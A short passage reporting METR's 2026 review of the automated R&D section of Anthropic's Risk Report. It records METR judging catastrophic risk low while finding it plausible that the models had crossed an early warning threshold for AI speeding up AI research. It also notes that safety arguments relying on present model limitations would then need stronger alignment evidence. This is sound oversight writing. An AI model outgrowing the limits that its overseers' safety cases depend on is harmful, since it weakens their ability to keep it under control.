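METR had much fuller access for its companion review of a different risk, that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. If AI does speed up AI research, models will outgrow their present limitations sooner, and safety arguments that depend on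 those limitations will need better evidence of alignment to replace them.
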